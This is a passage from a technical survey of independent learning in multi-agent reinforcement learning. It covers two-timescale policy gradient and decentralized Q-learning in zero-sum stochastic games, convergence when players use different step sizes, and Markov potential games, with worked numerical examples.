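Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first finite-time guarantee for independent policy-gradient learners in these games. The players meet in episodes, and every round has at least some fixed probability of ending the episode. Each player sees the state, its own action and its payoff. After an episode, both players estimate their gradients from the payoffs they received and move their policies:

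x ← x − η_x ∇_x V(x, y),  y ← y + η_y ∇_y V(x, y).

V(x, y) is the expected total payment from the first player, who uses policy x, to the second player, who uses policy y. The first player's step size η_x must be much smaller than the second player's step size η_y.

In single-table matching pennies, let x and y again be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half, so that V = 4xy. With equal step sizes, the players' outward spiral ends with both swinging between probabilities of 0 and 1. If the first player takes smaller steps, its swings become narrower. For small steps, x²/η_x + y²/η_y stays almost constant over a cycle, and y can't exceed 1/2, so x ends up within about

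½ √(η_x / η_y)

of the equilibrium. If the first player's steps are a hundredth the size of the second's, its probability of heads stays between about 45% and 55%, and no opponent can win more than about 0.1 per round from it on average. The fast player still swings between always showing heads and always showing tails.

The general guarantee is lopsided in the same way. For any target error ε, Daskalakis and colleagues give step sizes for which the slow player's policies x₁, …, x_N satisfy, in expectation,

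(1/N) Σᵢ max_y V(xᵢ, y) − min_x max_y V(x, y) ≤ ε.

The first term is the slow player's average loss, over its policies, against an opponent who best-responds to each one. The second is the least it could lose to such an opponent, which is the value of the game. The theorem does not cover the fast player's policies. The number of episodes N grows polynomially with 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, the longest expected length of an episode, and a measure of how hard it is to reach the states that matter. The step sizes are of order ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast one. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow player's step size is about 32,000 times smaller than the fast player's, though the proof does not optimize the exponents.

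The rule works because the fast player always has time to get close to a best response, so the slow player in effect descends max_y V(x, y), its worst-case loss. With one state, this function is convex and has no poor local minima. With many states, V is no longer convex, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove a property that can replace convexity. Against a fixed opponent policy, a policy at which the player's gradient is almost zero is almost a best response, as long as play starts often enough in the states that a best response would visit. Both players must also choose a random action now and then to keep their gradient estimates from varying too much.

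### Someone has to be slow

The players must agree in advance on who takes the small steps. Two copies of one program with the same settings would use the same step size, and in matching pennies their strategies would swing across the full range whatever that size was. As with the warehouse doors, the learners fail because they are identical, and assigning them different roles solves the problem.

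Anne Condon had found a similar pattern in 1990, in simpler games where only one player acts in each state. The players can cycle forever if both improve their policies step by step or if both jump to best responses, but they converge if one improves step by step and the other best-responds.

When players learn at equal speeds in one-state games, their policies cycle, but the averages of those policies approach an equilibrium, as they do for no-regret learners. The proof requires V to be convex in one player's policy and concave in the other's, so it does not apply to games with many states.

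Daskalakis and colleagues call learners strongly independent if they need no agreement on roles. They left open the problem of finding strongly independent policy-gradient rules with a guarantee. Their candidate was the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step and then moves from its original policy along the gradient found at the trial point. With equal step sizes, the method converged in their experiments, including some on random games with several states. But the usual way to prove convergence requires a condition that fails even in a game with one state and a stopping probability that depends on the actions.

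Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors then proved convergence for a related optimistic gradient rule in which both players have the same role, so they don't have to agree on roles. But Ozdaglar and colleagues note that when the players have to learn from samples, they must coordinate their timing, interacting for several steps in each iteration to estimate future payoffs.

### Two speeds inside each player

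Muhammed Sayin and several co-authors avoided both agreements by giving every player the same fast part and the same slow part. The first version, by Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, extends fictitious play. Each player treats a visit to state s as a one-round game, whose payoffs Q(s, a) are the immediate payoff of the joint action a plus the discounted value of what follows. It also keeps a belief μ(s) about how its opponent plays in that state. After the c-th visit, it updates both:

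μ(s) ← μ(s) + α_c [ opponent's action − μ(s) ]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β_c [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here v(s′) is what the player expects to earn in state s′ by best-responding to its belief. The ratio β_c/α_c tends to zero, so the payoffs of the one-round game hardly change while the beliefs adjust to them. Players can therefore learn about each other almost as if they were playing a single repeated game.

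A player needs to see its opponent's actions to use this rule, and the version above also requires it to know the payoffs and transition probabilities. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed these requirements. Their rule is radically uncoupled, and a player need not know that the game is zero-sum. The player keeps a value q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a value v(s) for each state. It chooses action a with probability π(a | s), proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much it explores. The two updates are

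q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + min{1, α_c / π(a | s)} · [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]

v(s) ← v(s) + β_c · [ Σ_b π(b | s) q(s, b) − v(s) ].

Each player updates its action values q quickly and its state values v slowly. A player who can't see its opponent can't form a belief about it, but the opponent's current policy affects the payoff of each action, so q serves the same purpose as a belief. Ordinary Q-learning would replace v(s′) with the largest action value in the next state, which changes as quickly as the opponent's behaviour does.

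The player updates only the value of the action it chooses, so the values of rarely chosen actions would lag behind without a correction. Dividing α_c by π(a | s) provides it. If α_c is 0.01, an action chosen a tenth of the time gets a step of 0.1 when it is chosen, and one chosen half the time gets a step of 0.02. Both average 0.01 per visit to the state.

### When the players' estimates stop summing to zero

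The payoffs in a zero-sum stochastic game sum to zero in every round, but the players' estimates of them may not. Suppose each player at the second table believes that the other shows heads 60% of the time. The player who wants to match plans to show heads and expects to win 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. The other plans to show tails and also expects to win 2. Their expected winnings therefore sum to 4. If a joint action at the first table always leads to the second and γ is 0.9, their estimated payoffs for that action will move towards a sum of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

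The players are then learning in a one-round game that is not zero-sum, at least as they see it. Shapley's example showed that fictitious play can cycle forever in such games, so its convergence in zero-sum repeated games is not enough to prove convergence here.

The proof shows that the fast updates limit this error and the slow ones reduce it. Let D be the largest absolute value of Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) over the joint actions in a state. While the beliefs adjust, Q₁ and Q₂ hardly change, and the sum v₁ + v₂ changes at the rate

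Q₁(s, a*) + Q₂(s, a*) − (v₁ + v₂),

where a* is the pair of best responses. The first two terms add up to at most D, so v₁ + v₂ falls whenever it is above D. It eventually stays below λD for any λ greater than 1, apart from an error that vanishes. The slow update then moves Q₁ + Q₂ towards γ times the expected value of v₁ + v₂ in the next state, because the immediate payoffs cancel out. This target is at most γλ times the largest D of any state. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.05 the factor is 0.945, so the discrepancy keeps shrinking until the one-round games are zero-sum again. From then on, the slow update follows a procedure that Shapley used to compute the value of the game, in which errors shrink by a factor of γ at each stage.

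David Leslie, Steven Perkins and Zibo Xu kept the sum at zero more simply, by having the players track one common estimate of future payoffs. This makes every one-round game zero-sum from the start. But because the players share an estimate, they are not learning independently.

### Conditions and remaining error

Both step sizes must tend to zero slowly enough that their sums are infinite, and β_c must fall faster than α_c. For example, α_c = c^(−0.9) and β_c = 1/c meet the conditions of Sayin and colleagues. The players must know a bound on their payoffs. They use it to limit their starting estimates and, if they lower the temperature to zero, to decide how quickly to lower it. They must also have the same discount factor. If one player counted a payment in the next round at 90% of its size and the other at 80%, the game would not be zero-sum, even though the payments in each round sum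 to zero.

The players must also keep returning to every state. If the temperature stays above some positive level, they keep trying every action, so it is enough that some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other. If the temperature tends to zero, every state must be reachable from every other whatever actions they choose. A game with two tables, where a pair of heads always keeps the players at their current table, could meet the first condition but not the second.

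With a temperature that settles at τ, the error in each state's value is eventually at most about

τ · log(|A₁||A₂|) · (3 − γ) / (1 − γ)²,

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the numbers of actions. The last factor is 15 for γ = 0.6 and 210 for γ = 0.9. If the temperature tends to zero in the prescribed way, so does the error. The players' time-averaged policies approach an equilibrium too, to within an error that also shrinks with τ.

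Sayin and colleagues simulated a game with five states, three actions per player and γ = 0.6, running the rule 20 times for each of two temperature schedules. In the first, the temperature settled at 0.0002, where the formula bounds the error at about 0.007. In the second, it tended to zero. The value estimates approached the equilibrium values in both cases, but the second temperature falls extremely slowly. It starts at 0.07, is still at 0.066 after a million visits to a state, and would take more than 10⁹⁸ visits to halve. At a constant temperature of 0.066, the formula bounds the error at about 2.2, when no value in the game can exceed 2.5. The rule evidently performs much better than its bound in this example, but exact convergence is guaranteed only in a limit that no player would come near.

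### Players with different step sizes

In these theorems both players use the same sequences α_c and β_c, so neither has to choose a role. But two separately written programs would probably use different sequences. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin and Cetiner, 2022) studies this case for the version based on fictitious play.

The players' estimates can also stop summing to zero when the players learn at different speeds. Suppose a joint action gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of −1, and leads to a state that both value at zero. Both players start with an estimate of 0. If player 1's slow step is 0.1 and player 2's is 0.05, their estimates after one update are 0.1 and −0.05, which sum to 0.05. This happens even if both have correct beliefs about each other, because the different steps scale the immediate payoffs by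 different amounts, so they no longer cancel.

Let d_α be the limit of the smaller fast step size divided by the larger one, and d_β the same ratio for the slow step sizes. Sayin and Cetiner proved that the players converge to an equilibrium if

γ < d_α · d_β.

The proof takes a weighted sum of the players' errors, with weights chosen so that the immediate payoffs cancel again. Each stage then multiplies this sum by about γ/(d_α d_β) instead of γ, so γ must be less than d_α d_β. If one player's fast steps are 90% as large as the other's and its slow steps 95% as large, γ must be less than 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

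The discount factor can also stand for the probability that the game continues after each round. A limit of 0.855 then covers games that last fewer than about seven rounds on average. For a game that lasts 100 rounds on average, γ is 0.99, and the theorem allows the players' step sizes to differ by only about half a percent at each speed.

Sayin and Cetiner simulated these ratios, 0.9 and 0.95, in a game with three states, four actions per player and γ = 0.8. The estimates converged to the equilibrium values and their sums went to zero. This follows from the theorem, since 0.8 is below the limit. Keeping γ below the limit is sufficient for convergence, but neither the proof nor the simulation shows that convergence fails above it.

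In a game with one state, players don't need to estimate the value of future states, so the limit does not apply. Players using fictitious play in a zero-sum repeated game converge for any step sizes whose ratio tends to a positive number, even if one player's steps are always a thousand times as large as the other's.

### Players who see and explore differently

In *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023) allowed players to differ in more ways at once. Each player may always see its opponent's actions, never see them, or see them with some fixed probability in each round. It may or may not know the game's payoffs and transition probabilities, and it may explore or always best-respond. When a player knows the game and sees its opponent's action, it updates the values of all its own actions, because it can work out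 what each would have earned. In all other rounds it updates only the value of the action it played. This family includes both fictitious play and the radically uncoupled rule.

In one-state games, none of these differences prevents convergence. Average play still approaches equilibrium when a player using fictitious play, who sees everything, faces a Q-learner that doesn't know it has an opponent, even if their step sizes differ by any constant factor. If the players keep exploring, they instead approach a quantal response equilibrium, in which they choose better actions more often but never with certainty.

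In stochastic games, Arslantas and colleagues proved convergence to within an error proportional to the players' temperatures, provided that

γ < d_α / 2.

The limit does not depend on the slow step sizes, whose ratio may even tend to zero. Differences in what the players see, what they know and how much they explore do not lower it either. Exploration affects which games the result covers, because a player who never explores may never visit some states. If neither player explores, every state must be reachable whatever actions they take.

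Even when players have identical settings, γ must be below one half, whereas earlier theorems covered every γ below 1. Arslantas and colleagues attribute this narrower range to allowing different slow step sizes, because the proof must then bound each player's error separately instead of bounding their sum. If the slow step sizes are the same, the argument appears to give γ < d_α, which would allow every γ below 1 when the fast step sizes are also the same. The two theorems give the following limits on γ.

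| Ratio of fast steps | Ratio of slow steps | Limit d_α · d_β | Limit d_α / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The later theorem allows a larger γ than the earlier one only if one player's slow steps are less than half the size of the other's. However, unlike the earlier theorem, it covers players who see only their own payoffs.

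The simulations used a game with two states, two actions per player, a discount factor γ of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.002, with 30 runs for each of three pairings. In the first, one player saw all of its opponent's actions and the other saw none. In the second, the less informed player saw its opponent's actions half the time, which made convergence faster. In the third, both players saw all of each other's actions but had different step sizes, with ratios of about 0.92 and 0.96. In all three, the average estimates stayed within the theorem's bounds, which allow an error of about 0.02. A discount factor of 0.3 describes a game that lasts about 1.4 rounds on average, so these runs provide little evidence about long games.

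### How many rounds the players need

The theorems on rules with two speeds inside each player concern the limit of infinitely many rounds. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the first convergence rates for independent learners of this best-response type who see only their own payoffs. In a one-state game, each player keeps values for its actions and moves its policy a small step towards the choice probabilities that those values imply. The number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε is of order 1/ε, ignoring logarithms, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds. With many states, the number is of order 1/ε², and the same reduction takes about a hundred times as many.

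These rates leave out a bias that comes from the temperature and does not shrink with more rounds. A lower temperature reduces the bias but makes exploration rarer. With two actions worth 1 and −1 and a temperature of 0.1, a player would choose the worse one about twice in a billion rounds, so the player would take a very long time to notice if that action improved.

In the version for many states, the players hold their state values fixed during an inner loop of many rounds, learn the resulting one-round games, and then update the values in an outer loop. To get a convergence rate, Chen and colleagues had to track how fast the sum of the two players' state values approaches zero, while Sayin's proof only had to show that it eventually does. Both players run the loops in step, so they need a common clock and loop length, although Chen and colleagues describe the rule as requiring no coordination.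 The slower updates of the original rule require neither.

*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) describes a payoff-based method for one-state games, built on online mirror descent, that needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ rounds to reach an error of ε. Under this bound, reducing the error to a tenth would take a hundred million times as many rounds. The guarantee applies to the players' latest policies and holds with high probability at any time. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) takes a first step towards removing the assumptions on how play moves between states. Its players see only the state and their own payoffs, and their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

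### Late starters and unfamiliar rivals

Players in the two-speed fictitious play don't need to start with the same estimates or at the same time. Both players see the state, so their counts of visits rise together without an agreed clock. If one player begins a thousand visits after the other and counts from its own first visit, the ratio of their step sizes still tends to 1, and the limit on γ stays at 1. The players also don't need common action labels or common random numbers.

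The form of the step sizes matters much more. If one player's fast steps are c^(−0.6) and the other's are c^(−0.7), the ratio of the second to the first tends to zero, so neither theorem on different step sizes applies for any positive γ. For one-state zero-sum games, Leslie and Collins proved in 2003 that a payoff-based rule can converge when the players learn on fully separate timescales. For games with many states, the policy-gradient theorem also allows very different speeds, but only if both players use gradient steps of the prescribed sizes.

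A player who follows the radically uncoupled rule learns approximately a best response to an opponent whose policy settles down and keeps using every action, however the opponent arrived at that policy. None of these theorems covers an opponent that keeps learning by a rule outside the family, such as policy gradient. Arslantas and colleagues list gradient-based learners as a subject for future work. A player who is unaware of its opponent can still run the rule, but it cannot check that the game is zero-sum or that the opponent's step sizes are close enough to its own.

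## Markov potential games and independent policy gradient

In a zero-sum game, a gradient step that helps one player hurts the other, and two players taking such steps can circle forever unless they learn at different speeds. In a Markov potential game, each player's gradient is part of the gradient of a single function, so players who don't know of each other climb that function together by following their own gradients. However, they can overshoot if their steps are too large for the number of players, and the equilibrium they reach may be bad for all of them.

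### The potential function

In a Markov potential game, when one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs, that player's expected total payoff Vᵢ and the potential Φ change by the same amount. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, require this to hold from every starting state.

Suppose the two shops in the price war alternate between quiet and busy weeks, and all payoffs double in a busy week. Let γ be 0.9 and start in a quiet week. If both shops always charge the high price and one switches to always charging the low price, that shop gains 0.3 in each quiet week and 0.6 in each busy one. Its total discounted gain is (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.81) = 4.42. The discounted sum of the weekly potentials rises by the same amount, so this sum can serve as Φ.

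This construction works whenever each state is a potential game and the players' actions don't affect which state comes next. If they do, a potential in every state is not enough. Leonardos and colleagues give an example that can be read as two people sharing a lamp, each with a switch. Pressing one switch turns the lamp on or off, and pressing both leaves it as it was. One person earns 2 in every round with the lamp on, and the other earns 2 in every round with it off. Within a round, neither person's action affects either payoff, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the two people are playing matching pennies over the next state. If one of them doesn't randomise, the other can choose the action that leads to their own preferred state.

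The lamp game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, while every Markov potential game has one. The players can reach one by starting from policies that maximise Φ and switching one at a time to a deterministic best response. No switch can lower Φ, which is already at its maximum, so they end at deterministic policies that also maximise it.

A Markov potential game can also include a state in which the players are opponents. Suppose that in the next round each player receives the payoff the other got in that state, scaled up to cancel the discount. Each player's discounted total over the two rounds is then the sum of the two payoffs, so both players want the same thing.

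### Why separate steps add up to one

By the definition, the difference Vᵢ − Φ does not change when player i alone changes its policy. It can depend only on the other players' policies, so

Vᵢ(π) = Φ(π) + Uᵢ(π₋ᵢ).

Differentiating with respect to player i's own policy removes the last term, so ∇ᵢVᵢ = ∇ᵢΦ. If every player takes a step of size η along its own gradient, the joint policy moves from π to π + η∇Φ(π), which is one step of centralized gradient ascent on Φ.

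After a gradient step, a player's probabilities may be negative or not sum to one, so each player moves to the nearest valid policy. The squared distance between two joint policies is the sum of the players' squared distances, so these separate corrections also give the nearest valid joint policy. The players need no messages, roles or common labels for their actions, because the structure of the game aligns their steps.

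Small steps raise Φ even if players use different step sizes. To first order, the increase is Σᵢ ηᵢ‖∇ᵢΦ‖², which is positive unless every player's gradient is zero. For larger steps, the curvature of Φ matters. If ∇Φ changes by at most β times the distance moved, a common step η raises Φ by at least

η(1 − βη/2)‖∇Φ‖²,

as long as no correction is needed. This is positive if η is below 2/β. Since Φ is bounded, it can't keep rising by large amounts, so the gradient must become small.

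If play reaches the relevant states often enough, a point where the gradient of Φ is nearly zero is an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is because a policy whose gradient is nearly zero is then nearly a best response, a property that Daskalakis and colleagues used for zero-sum games.

### The theorem and its step size

Leonardos and colleagues prove that players who know their exact gradients reach an ε-equilibrium, from which no player can gain more than ε, within

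T = 16nγD²S·A·Φ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

rounds, if they all use the step size

η = (1 − γ)³ / (2nγA).

Here n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any player has, and Φ_max a bound on the potential. D measures how much more often a policy can visit a state than play starts in it. For two players with two states and two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and the most favourable values D = Φ_max = 1, the bound is about 1.2 billion rounds. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the first T joint policies is an ε-equilibrium, and players who see only their own payoffs could not tell which.

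If players estimate their gradients from play, the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁶, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a million times as many rounds. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reduced this growth to 1/ε^4.5, so the same cut takes about 32,000 times as many. Each player corrects its previous gradient estimate with the newest sample, so the players don't have to agree on when to stop updating and collect a batch of data.

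In experiments, steps much larger than the theorem's can work. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight agents who choose among four places and prefer to be with others. If more than four agents choose the same place, all of them earn less until they spread out with at most two in each. The theorem's formula gives a step size of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for this game. The agents learned an equilibrium in all ten runs with steps of 0.0001, over 6,000 times as large. They also did so when each agent drew its own step size at random between 0.00005 and 0.0005. With steps of 0.001, they did not consistently converge.

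### Why the number of players matters

Mao and colleagues describe each agent as "completely oblivious of the existence of the others", but the step size in their theorem for exact gradients is 1/(4NAH³), where N is the number of agents and H is the length of an episode. Leonardos and colleagues also use a step size that depends on the number of players.

A small example shows why. Each of n players chooses a number xᵢ, and every player earns −½g², where g = x₁ + … + xₙ − 1 is the gap between their sum and 1. This is a common payoff, so it can serve as the potential. Each player's gradient is −g, so with step size h each player changes its number by −hg. The sum changes by −nhg, and the new gap is

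(1 − nh) g.

Play converges only if nh is below 2. With h = 0.1 and a starting gap of 1, the players do as follows.

| Players | Factor per round | Size of the gap after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 6.7 |
| 30 | −2 | about 1,000,000 |

A lone player could safely use any step h below 2. A program tested alone with h = 0.5 halves the gap in every round. With four copies of it, the gap would swing between −g and g forever, because each copy responds to the whole gap as if no other player were correcting it.

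This agrees with the theorem. The gradient of −½g² changes n times as fast when all n players move together as when one moves alone, so β = n and the limit 2/β is 2/n, as in the example. In the general theorem, β is 2nγA/(1 − γ)³, which is also proportional to n, and the prescribed step is 1/β.

The same problem arises when players choose probabilities, which are bounded. Suppose n players each decide whether to enter a narrow aisle, and all earn 1 if exactly one enters and 0 otherwise. If they all enter with the same probability x, the derivative of each player's expected payoff with respect to its own probability is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻²(1 − nx), which is zero at x = 1/n. Near that point, a round with step size h multiplies the distance from 1/n by about 1 − nh/e when n is large, so the players converge only if nh is below about 5.4.

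When players use different step sizes, the sum of their steps must stay below 2. In the first example, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − Σhᵢ, so if one player's step is 1.9, the other players' steps must total less than 0.1. If the players take turns and each sees the current gap, every update multiplies it by 1 − h, so the gap shrinks for any h below 2, however many players there are. A common clock makes this problem worse because it lets all the players correct the same gap at once.

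### Steps that shrink

A player who doesn't know the number of players n can let its step size h fall towards zero, so that nh eventually drops below 2 for any n. If the step sizes also sum to infinity, the players can still cover any distance.

They may do badly before then. With h = 1/t in round t, ten players increase the gap to 126 times its starting size by round 4 and close it only in round 10. With 50 players, the gap peaks at about 63 trillion times its starting size. Probabilities are bounded, so they can't grow like this, but players may still swing between extreme policies until their steps are small enough. Shrinking steps guarantee convergence eventually, but a player who doesn't know n can't tell how long it will take.

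Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, use such steps for players who "do not even know the existence of other players". Each player sees the state and its own payoffs. After playing a in state s, receiving r and moving to s′, it makes two updates:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Σ_b π(b | s′) q(s′, b) − q(s, a) ]

π(s) ← π(s) + β [ best action in s according to q − π(s) ].

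The step α shrinks with the number of times the player has played a in s, and β shrinks faster, with the number of visits to s. The values q can then track the slowly changing policies. As each policy moves towards a best response, Φ rises at a rate at least proportional to the players' total possible gains from switching. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability one, but they give no convergence rate.

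The players may use different step sizes. After k visits, for example, player i may use αᵢ = zᵢk^(−0.6) for its values and βᵢ = yᵢk^(−0.9) for its policy, where zᵢ and yᵢ are any positive constants of its own. One player may therefore always learn a thousand times as fast as another. But the ratio between two players' steps must stay within fixed limits, so in effect the players must share the exponents. Every player's policy steps must also become negligible next to every other player's value steps. If one player's exponents are 0.6 and 0.7 and another's are 0.8 and 0.9, the first player's policy eventually changes too fast for the second player's values to follow.

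The theorem also allows players to explore at any fixed rate, which is too permissive. In the climbing game, suppose both players intend to play c but choose at random 20% of the time. Player 1's average payoff is then 3.67 for b and 4.33 for c, because b loses 30 whenever player 2 plays a. Player 1 therefore stays with c, and so does player 2. But (c, c) is not an equilibrium, since if player 2 always played c, player 1 would earn 6 from b and only 5 from c. Player 1 would move to b only if the players explored less than 12% of the time. More generally, the players learn to respond to partners who explore, so their intended policies are close to an equilibrium only if exploration is rare.

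In Maheshwari and colleagues' algorithm, players learn values quickly and policies slowly, whereas Sayin and colleagues' rule for zero-sum games does the reverse. Maheshwari and colleagues leave games that have no potential function to future work, and a player who is unaware of the others can't tell whether its game has one.

### Games that almost have a potential

Few real games have an exact potential. Guo and colleagues introduced Markov α-potential games, in which a player's gain from changing its policy may differ from the change in Φ by up to α. Every game belongs to this class if α is large enough, so a result is useful only if α can be small.

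*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) measures learning by Nash regret, the most that any player could gain in a round by changing its policy alone, and bounds its average over T rounds. In one version of the method, players hold their policies fixed until they have visited every state often enough. Part of the average regret then shrinks like T^(−1/4), where T counts these periods. In the other version, players update their policies at every step from a single payoff. That part then shrinks like T^(−2/15), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 32 million times as many steps. Players can learn much faster with exact values. Etesami cites work by Sun and colleagues in which the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε grows only as 1/ε, under an additional condition on the players' values.

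The rest of the regret does not shrink with time. One term grows with the sixth root of α, so reducing it to a tenth requires an α a million times smaller. For games whose potential adds up state by state, like the shops with quiet and busy weeks, Etesami proves a sharper bound that adds α itself rather than its sixth root. Another term depends on how much one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. With γ = 0.9 and payoffs between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 10 by switching. If one player can shift the next state's distribution by at most 1%, this term is about 1, ignoring constants. At 10% it is about 17, which is more than any player could gain, so the bound guarantees nothing. These guarantees therefore suit large systems in which no individual has much influence on the state. In one of Etesami's examples, job owners send work to shared machines.

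Etesami calls the version without pauses asynchronous because players revise only their policy for the current state. But they all see that state and revise in the same step, so they still share a clock. In the first version, players also need to know the number of players (n), how far the game is from having a potential (α), and how long they will play (T), because they use these to calculate their step size and minimum exploration. Both versions also assume that, from any state, players who keep exploring reach every other state within a limited time with at least some fixed probability.

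### Players who see only part of the state

An approximate potential also appears when players can't see the whole state. Jordan and Kamgarpour study players who each influence only their own part of the state and receive noisy observations of it. A player's best action may then depend on everything it has seen, so Jordan and Kamgarpour limit each player to its last m observations and the actions between them. Treating this shortened history as the state gives a new game with an approximate potential.

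The approximation works if old information loses its value. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that each step reduces the effect of earlier beliefs by a factor of 1 − ρ. For a game of H steps, shortening the history to length m then changes a player's expected payoff by at most 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1). With H = 20 and ρ = ½, this bound falls below 0.1 at m = 15. Even with two observations and two actions, a player has about 537 million histories of that length to learn about. The amount of learning required doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players, but it can be very large for each of them.

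In each iteration, the players keep their policies fixed for many episodes, estimate the values of their actions, and move a small step towards the best ones. The small steps matter because players who all jump to their best responses can cycle, like the two robots who keep changing doors together. The theorem also requires that each stage of the game has a potential, that every observation is possible in every state, and that the players' policies keep reaching the histories that a best response would reach. Besides the common algorithm and a step size that depends on the number of players, the players need a common schedule of iterations.

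### Players who each control their own state

If each player controls its own part of the state and can see it exactly, some guarantees hold without a potential. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. A household's state is the energy in its battery, which depends on its own consumption and the weather. If the households are far apart, their weather is roughly independent. The households affect one another only through the price of electricity, which depends on total demand.

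Such a game can be rewritten as one without states. Let ρᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) be the long-run share of time that player i spends in its own state sᵢ playing aᵢ. The players' states move independently, so the long-run share of a joint state and action is the product of these shares. Player i's average payoff is then

Σ ρ₁(s₁, a₁) · … · ρₙ(sₙ, aₙ) · rᵢ(s, a),

summed over all joint states and actions. This is linear in ρᵢ, just as a player's expected payoff in a repeated game is linear in its action probabilities. No-regret methods can therefore work here, although they generally fail to carry over to games with many states.

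A player must learn how its own state moves before it can know which shares it can achieve. In the 2023 method, players hold their policies fixed while they gather data, and they all receive a signal when an episode ends. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) removes the episodes and the signal. Players learn from every step, and each revises its estimate of how its own state moves whenever it has collected enough new data.

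With high probability, each player's average regret falls like 1/√T, ignoring logarithms, so the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The time needed depends on the size of each player's own state space. Twenty households, each with ten battery levels, have 10²⁰ joint states, but each household only has to explore its own ten. The theorem assumes that the past's effect on each player's state fades quickly and that players keep visiting all their own states.

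Convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium also requires that the step sizes shrink and that the equilibrium be variationally stable, which roughly means that the players' gradients, taken together, lead towards it from anywhere. Variational stability can replace the assumption that the game has a potential, but a household that knows only its own battery and bills could not check whether it holds.

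### Which equilibrium the players reach

When the policy-gradient theorems apply, players reach a point where the potential function Φ is nearly flat, which may not be its maximum. In the climbing game, players who start by choosing all three actions equally often and take small steps end at (b, b) instead of the best outcome, as Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners did.

Players can even stop at a point that is not a local maximum. In the warehouse door example, let a and b be the amounts by which the two robots' probabilities of choosing door A exceed one half. Their common payoff is ½ − 2ab, so a gradient step takes (a, b) to (a − 2hb, b − 2ha). If the robots start with the same probability, a and b stay equal and both probabilities approach one half, the equilibrium that earns them only 0.5 per round. Any initial difference between a and b grows by a factor of 1 + 2h each round until the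 robots take different doors. Noise in the robots' gradient estimates would create such a difference. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether players in Markov potential games reach deterministic equilibria from most starting points, as they sometimes do in games with one state.

Reaching the maximum of Φ may not make the players better off either. In the price war, gradient learners reach it from any starting point, and both shops end up charging the low price. The potential measures what each player gains by changing its own policy, but not how that change affects the others.

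Mao and colleagues prove that in games that meet a smoothness condition like the one Roughgarden used for repeated games, each player gets at least a fixed fraction of what it would earn at the maximum of Φ, minus a small error. That maximum gives a team its best possible payoff, but in the price war it is the shops' worst joint outcome, so the guarantee is of little use to them. Leonardos and colleagues list as an open question how far the total payoff at an equilibrium of a Markov potential game can fall below the best possible total.

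### What the players share

| Result | What the players reach | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | An approximate Nash equilibrium at some point | Rule, rounds and a step size that depends on n |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | The set of Nash equilibria, if exploration is rare | Rule and the rates at which steps shrink |
| Etesami, approximate potentials | Low average Nash regret, down to a fixed error | Rule, clock and settings based on n, α and T |
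| Jordan and Kamgarpour | An approximate Nash equilibrium at some point | Rule, schedule and a step size that depends on n |
| Etesami, separate states | An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium | Rule, but no episodes or signals |

Players in a potential game depend less on a common learning rule than the theorems suggest. If one player improves its own payoff by any method while the others keep their policies fixed, the potential Φ rises by the same amount. Two programs with different rules can therefore both raise Φ if they take turns or make small enough changes. But no theorem here covers every combination of rules, and a player whose changes lower its own payoff also lowers Φ.

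A learner has no difficulty with a partner that never changes, as long as the learner takes small enough steps and keeps reaching the states that matter. But a partner that keeps making large changes can prevent everyone from converging. In the example with the gap, one player with a step size above 2 makes the gap grow, whatever positive step sizes the others choose.

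## Q-learners that explore in common phases

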